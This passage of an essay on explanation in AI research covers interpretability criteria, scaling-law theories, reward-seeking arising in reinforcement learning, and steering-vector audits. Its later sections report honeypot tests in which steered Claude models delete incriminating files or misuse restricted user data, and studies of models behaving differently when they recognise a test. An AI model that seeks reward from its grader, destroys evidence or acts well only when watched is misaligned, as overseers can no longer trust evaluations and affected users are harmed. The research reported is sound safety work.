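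Accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observations:

Acc(E) = P(x | E)

Unification measures how far the explanation connects observations that would otherwise seem independent:

Unif(E) = average of log [ P(x | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … ) ]

The average is over the observations one might make. In the kitchen example, suppose a shared power line fails on one evening in 100, and nothing else ever silences the fridge or darkens the neighbours' windows. A silent fridge and dark windows then each have a probability of 0.01. The probability of both is also 0.01, whereas it would be 0.0001 if they were independent. The ratio of these two joint probabilities is 100, and its base-2 logarithm is about 6.6 bits. An evening on which the line holds adds almost nothing, so the average over many evenings is much smaller.

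The third formula is for a virtue that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that good explanations are hard to vary. An explanation has this virtue if no small change to it would increase

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation, for example its length in bits. A patch that improves the fit by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to state lowers the total by 7, so the explanation is better without it. In the network that adds modulo 113, a sixth frequency is present in the first layer but hardly used afterwards. Adding it to the account would make the account longer without improving its predictions much.

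Depth is not on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of virtues. The nearest thing to it is the requirement of a causal chain, which an explanation either meets or fails. This works like the minimum of one mechanism in Mackonis's scheme, but without his credit for further levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a reason to leave depth out, since they want virtues that indicate truth, and additional levels of mechanism do not by themselves make an explanation more probable. But their formula for hard-to-varyness gives a high score to any short statement that fits well, so Kepler's third law would score extremely well. Only the causal condition excludes such fits. Among accounts that meet this condition, the formulas could score a brief account with a large gap in the middle above a longer one that fills the gap.

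Another virtue, fruitfulness, partly makes up for this. It is the probability an explanation gives to observations made after it was proposed. If those include the results of new interventions, a deeper explanation has more chances to do well. The "@@" experiment is a success of that kind.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the list to rate methods. Sorting a network's inputs into clusters fails the causal condition. Circuits meet it but do poorly on unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and rarely look for principles that connect the circuits. Compact proofs rate best, because a more accurate explanation gives a stronger guarantee, a simpler one gives a faster program, and one without a real mechanism seldom gives a useful guarantee. However, nobody knows how to make them work for large models, where many small deviations would add up to more than the right answer's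 lead over the others.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A method that finds explanations everywhere is as uninformative as one that finds none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because they had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. When Méloux and colleagues ran the model on 300 film reviews, some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple formula fitted to the activations predicted this better than chance.

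A standard correction for the number of tests removes the correlations, but Méloux and colleagues list harder cases. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract plausible features from random transformers, and even causal methods have yielded explanations of random networks. There seem to be two reasons. Methods that only observe a network can find many formulas that fit the same activations. Methods that intervene have trouble with redundancy. A network may have several circuits that could each produce a behaviour alone, so removing one of them shows very little. Similarly, if a hospital's lights stay on after someone cuts the mains, the mains may still have been powering them until the generator took over.

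Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like a constant in a regression. The researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, including questions about interventions, and a set of admissible explanations. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer implied by e)

where D measures how different the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest error. If several share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. Researchers should also state their uncertainty and run the same analysis on networks with random weights or from an early stage of training.

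On this view a mechanistic claim is itself a fit to records of what happened inside the network. How much it differs from an ordinary fit to data depends on which questions the researcher includes. A formula fitted only to activations is like the barometer, while an account that also has to match the results of interventions is closer to Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage-clamp equations. Méloux and colleagues point out that removing questions can never reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. So requiring answers to more what-if questions, which Hitchcock and Woodward use to measure depth, also helps to eliminate rival explanations.

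Méloux and colleagues say that someone who believes a network runs one particular algorithm can accept all this, because the evidence still has to single out that algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi might reply that we can use simplicity and the other virtues to choose between explanations that fit equally well. This sometimes works, but an earlier study of small networks found many incompatible circuits that were all accurate and had no unnecessary parts.

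The account of addition modulo 113 holds up fairly well by these standards. Nanda and colleagues applied their measures to the network from the start of training, which is one of the controls that Méloux and colleagues recommend, and found that early on the five frequencies did not contribute to its performance. This supports the claim that the finished network depends on those frequencies, but it does not rule out the Pizza algorithm, which also uses them.

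### How many neurons are legible

Researchers turned to features and sparse autoencoders mainly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this was largely a mistake. Some of the original evidence came from a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0.

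Cammarata gets very different figures with better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

| Share of neuron directions | Finding |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata attributes many of the apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Another neuron responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to some unrelated text, but in many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The tool did not reveal this because it analysed only the preceding text.

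Cammarata got a similar result with InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Retraining it with an improved layout but the same size and data raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99 or 100 percent. This is stronger evidence than the percentages for Qwen, because the share should not have risen if overcrowding had forced the network to mix unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that neurons describe a language model's activations as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and used neurons to trace circuits.

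The percentages are less solid. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the figures depend on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on what qualifies as a single job. They also rest on judgements about labels, and people can find a common theme in almost any list of texts. Running the same audit on a network with random weights would show how often raters see a single job where there is none.

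An interpretable neuron is also only one part of a mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attention heads contribute four times as much to the character count as the neurons, and no single head produces the whole curve. Even with an accurate label for every neuron, a researcher would still have to work out how the heads build the count and compare it with the line width.

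## Laws fitted to training runs and theories that derive them

Developers who plan a new language model have to choose its size and the amount of training text before there are any neurons or attention heads to study. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs that relate a model's error to its size, data or computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used one to more than 400 language models:

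L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

The loss L is the average of −ln p over many tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guessing among seven equally likely tokens would give a loss of about 2. N is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is not fully predictable. The constants E, A, B, a and b come from the fit.

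### The 2022 constants and their correction

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more text. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their third method, fitting the formula, gave results that disagreed with those of the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that the published constants did not fit the data. The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and rounding in the original paper distorted the predictions further. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

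| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Re-estimated in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.9367, and the 2024 constants give 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. The next table compares these losses with those for a smaller model that is within the range of the original runs and for a much larger model.

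| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.133 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 1.773 | 1.865 |

The two sets of constants give almost the same result for the smallest model but differ by 0.09 for the largest. That difference is large relative to the whole improvement from Chinchilla to the largest model, which is 0.16 with the 2022 constants and 0.11 with the 2024 ones.

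The two sets of constants differ even more on how best to use computing power, which is roughly proportional to N × D. With the amount used to train Chinchilla, the predicted loss is lowest for a model of about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens under the 2022 constants. Under the 2024 constants, it is lowest for 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. With 10,000 times as much computing power, the best size would be about 2 trillion parameters under the 2022 constants and 8 trillion under the 2024 constants.

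The error did little harm, because the other two methods had produced better recommendations. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance on dividing computing power. But scaling laws are easy to get wrong. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can change the conclusions, and that many of the papers do not fully report these choices.

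The Chinchilla formula is also open to doubt. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival on the same training runs. Both fit closely, with an R² of 0.995 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.998 for the rival, but the rival's error was only about a third as large when extrapolating to larger models. Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for different regressions that fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies it to scaling laws.

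### Which what-if questions the formula answers

A scaling law is a better basis for interventions than most fits, because researchers choose the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training text (D) themselves. Its constants therefore summarise the results of interventions, as the rates from Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage clamp do. With the 2024 constants, doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower its loss by 0.0175, and doubling its training text would lower it by 0.0168. If these predictions are right, the law meets Hitchcock and Woodward's threshold for an explanation of Chinchilla's loss, though perhaps a shallow one.

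The formula has no variable for the kind of text or the design of the network. Someone who wants to train on legal documents, or to use a network other than a transformer, has to run new experiments and fit new constants, just as an experimenter on Mars would have to replace the 4.9 in Galileo's law.

It also gives very little information about particular abilities, because L is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic, and a model that learns arithmetic cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.0005. A developer could therefore predict L perfectly without knowing whether the next model will be able to add.

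A deeper account would derive the constants, especially the exponents a and b, from the data and the way networks learn. Researchers could then use it to work out how the constants would change with different data.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer such a derivation. They suppose that what a model learns comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list, and the model has either learned it or not. In the notation of the formula above, the derivation has four steps:

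1. Rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token. Assume that the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k¹⁺ᵃ.
2. Assume that training adds skills in this order, and that each lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it. After n skills, the loss above E is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing, which is roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ.
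3. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N. The extra loss from limited size is then proportional to 1/Nᵃ, as in the fitted formula.
4. If a model must see some fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn has a frequency proportional to 1/D. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), so the extra loss from limited data falls with the exponent b = a/(1 + a).

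If a = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. On this scale, the frequencies of the skills after the tenth add up to 0.095, and those after the twentieth to 0.049, so learning twice as many skills halves the extra loss. But the twentieth skill is a quarter as common as the tenth, so learning it takes four times as much text. The extra loss is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of text, so b = 1/2.

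If its assumptions are right, this account makes predictions that the fitted formula cannot. Training on text with relatively more examples of rare skills should change the exponents. One could also forecast how much text a model needs to learn a particular skill. If a skill helps with one token in a million and takes 1,000 examples to learn, the model needs about a billion tokens.

The derivation does not reproduce the whole formula, though. In Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, more data always helps a little, even for a small model, whereas in the skills model a full network gains nothing from more data. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that in practice developers can trade parameters against data, which their model does not allow.

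### How well the skills model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to decide whether three particular digits of a binary string included an odd number of ones. The researchers set the subtasks' frequencies to follow the assumed pattern with a = 0.4. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, as the theory requires. The predicted exponents were less accurate. For the number of training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because the network learned rare subtasks faster than expected.

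The theory is harder to test on language models because nobody has a list of their skills. Michaud and colleagues found a size exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available models. From this, the theory predicts that skill frequencies are proportional to 1/k¹·⁰⁸. To estimate the frequencies, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that a change in the weights would affect similarly. The group sizes fell off roughly as 1/k¹·²⁴, which matches the prediction within the method's stated uncertainty of at least 0.2. But the same method gave an exponent of about 1.1 on the artificial problem, where the true value was 1.4, so this test could hardly have shown that the theory was wrong.

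The relation b = a/(1 + a) is easier to check. The 2022 Chinchilla value of a = 0.34 implies b ≈ 0.25, fairly close to the published 0.28. Michaud and colleagues noted that the published exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to the rival prediction that a and b are equal. The 2024 re-estimation corrected an error in the curve fit that had made their skills model look better than its rival. With a = 0.348, the model implies b ≈ 0.26, but the corrected value is 0.366, much closer to a.

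*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which learning one skill triggers learning the next. Learning n skills then takes time proportional to n, however rare the later ones are, so the exponents for network size and training time are equal. This seems to agree better with published scaling laws. Neither model can be the whole explanation, because if the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k, both imply that making a network larger does not improve it at all, which is clearly false.

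The riskiest part of the theory, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that skills are separate. They found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. This could be because most tokens need several skills, but a gradual process would look similar. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more recent evidence on whether skills are separate and on the order in which models learn them. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that the average hides. Other researchers found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The sudden improvements support the idea of separate skills, but the order suggests that frequency alone does not determine when a model learns each one.

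### Exponents from the statistics of text

A theory makes a stronger prediction if someone can measure its inputs before looking at the scaling curve. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the data exponent from two properties of the training text.

Two properties of text follow power laws. A longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, so that after n tokens the uncertainty exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to 1/nᵞ. The statistical connection between two tokens also weakens with distance, and its strength is proportional to 1/nᵝ for tokens n places apart.

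A model can only use a connection that stands out from chance coincidences in its training data. In a text of D tokens, the coincidences have a typical size proportional to 1/√D. The longest useful distance n is therefore the one at which 1/nᵝ is about equal to 1/√D, so n is proportional to D^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives

L − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

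Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. At these values, doubling the useful context takes 2¹·⁷⁶ ≈ 3.4 times as much text and reduces the extra loss by about 20 percent.

| Training text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

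Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text and found exponents compatible with both predictions. They also tested the mechanism more directly by measuring the loss separately for each context length. According to the theory, longer contexts should reduce the loss only once there is enough data to detect the more distant connections. When they rescaled the loss curves for different context lengths by the amounts the theory specifies, the curves nearly coincided.

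The prediction has no constants fitted to the scaling curve, but both γ and β come from other fitted curves. Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks, because counting every possible long context is not feasible. Several kinds of network gave similar values, which supports the claim that γ is a property of the text. The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to use any context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues found this to be true of their transformers for short contexts, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks.

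Their experiments used contexts of a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at a time. It is not known whether the same mechanism limits these models. The theory also covers only the data exponent, when a larger model or more computing power would not help.

Researchers can derive a power law in other ways. Cagnetta and colleagues report that Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law scaling in networks trained on random walks, though the data had no obvious power law. Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that power-law scaling can also arise when a network stores many features in too few dimensions. A straight line on a graph of log loss against log data is therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms. The curves for separate context lengths are better evidence for Cagnetta and colleagues' account, because the skills model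 gives no reason to expect them to coincide.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and 12 colleagues, including Michaud, write that they believe results like these are the beginning of a general theory. They call the theory "learning mechanics", because training moves a network's weights through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object.

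Among other things, they want the theory to make quantitative predictions, to be useful to engineers and to be explicit about where it fails. Their first requirement is that it start from a basic description of training: the network's architecture, the data, the measure of error and the rule that updates the weights. Researchers may make other assumptions along the way, but must eventually explain them from these four ingredients. Michaud and colleagues' assumption that networks learn separate skills in order of frequency does not yet meet this standard, though a result for simpler networks partly shows how it might. In networks without the nonlinear function g, theorists can solve the equations of training under simplifying assumptions, and in the solution the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first.

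Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found in data before anyone could derive them. Physicists later derived Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, from the motion of molecules. Simon and colleagues think the regularity of scaling laws suggests that a simple explanation exists, but say that nobody yet knows what determines the exponents in general. They cite Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress toward an answer.

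The comparison proves less than it seems, because the laws that became famous are mostly the ones that were later explained. Eighteenth-century astronomers used the Titius–Bode law to calculate the planets' distances from the sun, and it also fitted Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781. But the law put Neptune nearly 30 percent too far from the sun, and it still has no accepted derivation.

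A better argument for learning mechanics is a regularity that theorists have already partly derived. It concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. If each training step uses all the data, sharpness usually rises and then stays near 2/η, where η is the learning rate that sets the size of the steps. Suppose the loss along that direction is ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the sharpness. Its slope is sx, so one step changes x to

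x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

With η = 0.1, a sharpness of 19 multiplies x by −0.9 at each step, so the weights swing back and forth but approach the minimum. A sharpness of 21 multiplies x by −1.1, so the swings grow. The boundary is 20, or 2/η. In a real network the loss is not an exact parabola, and Damian and colleagues showed that growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. The derivation also implies that intervening to halve the learning rate should double the level at which sharpness settles, and experiments with several learning rates agree. The initial rise in sharpness remains unexplained for realistic networks.

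Simon and colleagues also respond to doubts that such a theory is possible, given that networks have billions of interacting weights. They reply that networks are complex, but researchers can measure every weight and repeat every experiment. Physicists likewise derive the gas law without following every molecule. They assume an infinite number of particles, and the resulting law works well for real gases.

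In an early attempt to do the same for networks with infinitely many units per layer, the networks' internal activations hardly changed during training, so the networks could not learn new features. Theorists later found that scaling down the output gives an infinitely wide network that does learn features. Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that engineers have succeeded without much theory by pointing out that steam engines also came before thermodynamics, which then explained far more than engines.

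Proponents of learning mechanics expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does with biology. A network trained to add modulo 113 shows how the two fields might divide the work. Nanda and colleagues found the parts of the network that do the addition, but could not predict when it would switch from memorising to adding. A theory of training should be able to predict this from the data, the weight decay and the learning rate.

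### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task so that the model makes similar attempts more often. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures that make some traits more common during this training. It is meant to help developers find and remove the pressures that favour harmful traits.

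A simplified example shows how selection can explain a trait without describing circuits. Suppose a model checks its work in 10 percent of its attempts, and succeeds in 60 percent of those attempts and 40 percent of the rest. If each round of training makes the model imitate only its successful attempts, the share with checking rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.36), or about 14 percent, after one round and to about 87 percent after ten. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio is similar, since it does not describe how any animal's body produces sons or daughters.

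This kind of explanation is abstract in Weslake's sense, because it covers any model with the same success rates, whatever goes on inside it. Developers can use it to work out what would happen if they changed the reward, but not which activations to change in the finished model to stop it from checking its work.

Van der Weij and colleagues' framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 100 times rarer than each trick that works on only one kind of task, and that each round of training makes any useful strategy 1.5 times as common relative to the alternatives. After 20 rounds on one kind of task, the trick for that task is still 100 times more common than reward-seeking.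 But with one round on each of 20 kinds of task, reward-seeking benefits from all 20 rounds and each trick from only one, so reward-seeking ends up about 22 times more common than any of the tricks. In a toy model from the forum post *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training also makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying the framework in experiments with several training setups and models. One could test the prediction about variety directly by training copies of the same model for equally long, some on few kinds of task and others on many.

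The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking at all. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader and its users had different preferences. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because both compared stages of training rather than more and less varied tasks.

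## When a causal handle is explanation enough

Developers who have to decide this month whether to release a model cannot wait for a theory of its training or a full map of its circuits. But they often have a causal handle, an internal variable they can manipulate to change a behaviour even though nobody knows its place in the wider mechanism. The most common handles in language models are steering vectors. They take little compute to find, and in 2025 a set of them changed how Anthropic interpreted one of its safety tests.

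### Finding and applying a steering vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as polite and rude ones. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use pairs that share a question x and differ only in the answer. For honesty, x might ask whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer y⁺ and "No" as the dishonest answer y⁻. The vector s is the average difference between the activations a at one layer:

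s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

Both halves of a pair use the same question, so its topic and wording mostly cancel out. To steer the model, the researchers add λs at that layer, with a positive λ to make honest answers more likely and a negative λ to make them less likely.

This meets Hitchcock and Woodward's threshold for an explanation. The generalisation relates λ to the chance of an honest answer, and changing λ from 0 to 1 is a testing intervention. If the change makes honest answers more likely, λ helps to explain them, even though nobody has traced the steps from that layer to the answer.

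But the test concerns only the direction s, which the researchers chose to label "honesty". If the honest answer in every training pair were "Yes", s might only make the model say "Yes". λ would then still explain the answers even though honesty didn't. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes other causes of the outcome along with the intended one, and adding a vector to thousands of activations at once can easily do this.

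### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model in September 2025, describes a test with 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model plays a company's assistant that has been passing confidential techniques to students. The model learns from emails that a scan will soon find the evidence, and that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, took misaligned actions in about 11 percent of the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none. But in more than 80 percent of cases, the new model wrote that the scenario looked like a test. It might have been better behaved than its predecessor, or it might have behaved well because it noticed the test.

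Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors in activation space that might represent evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then subtracted these vectors at every token and repeated the test, along with two others.

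| Test | Unsteered responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions with a vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–5% for most vectors, 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9 percent is the highest of 14 figures, each based on 100 prompts, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If every vector had a true rate of 4 percent and the results were independent, there would still be about an even chance that at least one of the 14 reached 8 percent. A more reliable finding is that several vectors produced some misaligned actions, while ten randomly chosen features of the same strength produced none. Disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to produce such actions. This control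 is weaker evidence about the four vectors from prompt pairs, because their strengths varied and the researchers matched the random features' strength only to that of the other features.

The experiment shows that if these representations had been weaker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have misbehaved in some of the honeypots, so its perfect score depended partly on them. The score also reflected some real improvement, because even with the most effective vector, the new model misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so 11 percent of the time. On research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 percent of the time, while steering brought the new model only to a few percent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also doubts that awareness of testing was the main reason for the better scores, because the model improved even in tests it could not tell apart from real use. The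 steering comparisons would understate the role of awareness if the vectors removed only part of it.

Anthropic acknowledges that it does not yet understand the mechanism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. The system card more cautiously points out that noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by adding such a reminder to the scenarios while they subtract the vector. If the model misbehaved because it lacked a reminder, it should now mostly behave well. If it had behaved well only to pass a test, the reminder should make less difference.

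A vector might also contain some of the model's representation of ethics as well as its representation of tests, although none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour. Or the steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the students, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which would fit that explanation. But in another scenario, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that this violated the policy, so it could evidently still read the rule and see that it applied.

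Manipulating a variable shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Anthropic therefore took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the features predicted which were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance, so their natural variation explains little of why the model behaved well on one occasion and badly on another.

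### How much change a steering vector survives

By Hitchcock and Woodward's measure, a handle provides a deeper explanation if it keeps working under more changes. Steering vectors do poorly by this measure, partly because they are sensitive to changes in their own strength. Anthropic found that weak steering had hardly any effect and strong steering made the text incoherent, so the researchers adjusted the strength by hand. They had to steer less strongly in long conversations than on single prompts.

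The effect also varies from one prompt to another. Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights. On average the vectors worked, but for about a third of the questions they made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3 percent for some behaviours to 50 percent for others, where steering was as likely to push a single answer the wrong way as the right way.

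For example, suppose a layer has two units and there are three training pairs. If the differences in activations are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), which points roughly the same way as all three. If the differences are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), the average is (1, 0), which is at right angles to two of them, so adding it wouldn't help with questions like those two. Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better, and pushed fewer answers the wrong way, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

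Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues tried seven types, which performed about equally well even though some of the resulting vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), also found that no type was clearly best, and suggests that the difficulty lies mainly in how the model represents the behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for measurements of the training activations that would predict how well a vector will work.

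Knowing the surrounding circuit can also help with this. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, this deepens the explanation in the most fundamental way, because it turns a background condition into a variable.

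Steering can also have unintended effects on behaviour. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that it modestly lowers a model's performance on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a more serious effect, in which a narrow change to a model leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

Finally, a vector that works on one version of a model may have a different effect on another. When Anthropic repeated the honeypot experiment on the earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting the vectors produced many more misaligned actions, in some cases at a rate above Claude Sonnet 4's 11 percent. Larger models may also rely on other cues. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), they recognise tests more from the situation and less from the layout of the prompt.

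Checking whether the steering has worked is also getting harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two later Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being in a test without prompting in 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent. An auditor who subtracts a vector and then counts unprompted mentions of testing therefore learns less from the newer model.

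### Prompts and other baselines

Prompting is often a simpler way to change what a model does. *AxBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods of steering language models, found that simple baselines, above all prompting, worked better than sparse-autoencoder features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. It found that steering with features chosen and named using labelled examples worked nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. Steering with single neurons may work as well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that the fixed vectors that neurons add to a model's activations steer it about as well as trained methods.

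Donnelly and colleagues compared prompts and vectors on evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning. The symbol therefore indicates when the model treats a prompt as a test. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the symbol.

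| Prompts | No steering | Told it is an evaluation | Vector towards evaluation | Told it is not an evaluation | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A single sentence in the prompt usually had more effect than the vector, and the difference was largest on the general-knowledge questions. But the wording mattered. When the sentence said that the model was in deployment, rather than that it was not in an evaluation, the symbol still appeared in 98.3 percent of the general-knowledge answers. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the model may not treat deployment and evaluation as mutually exclusive, since developers can evaluate a model that is already in use.

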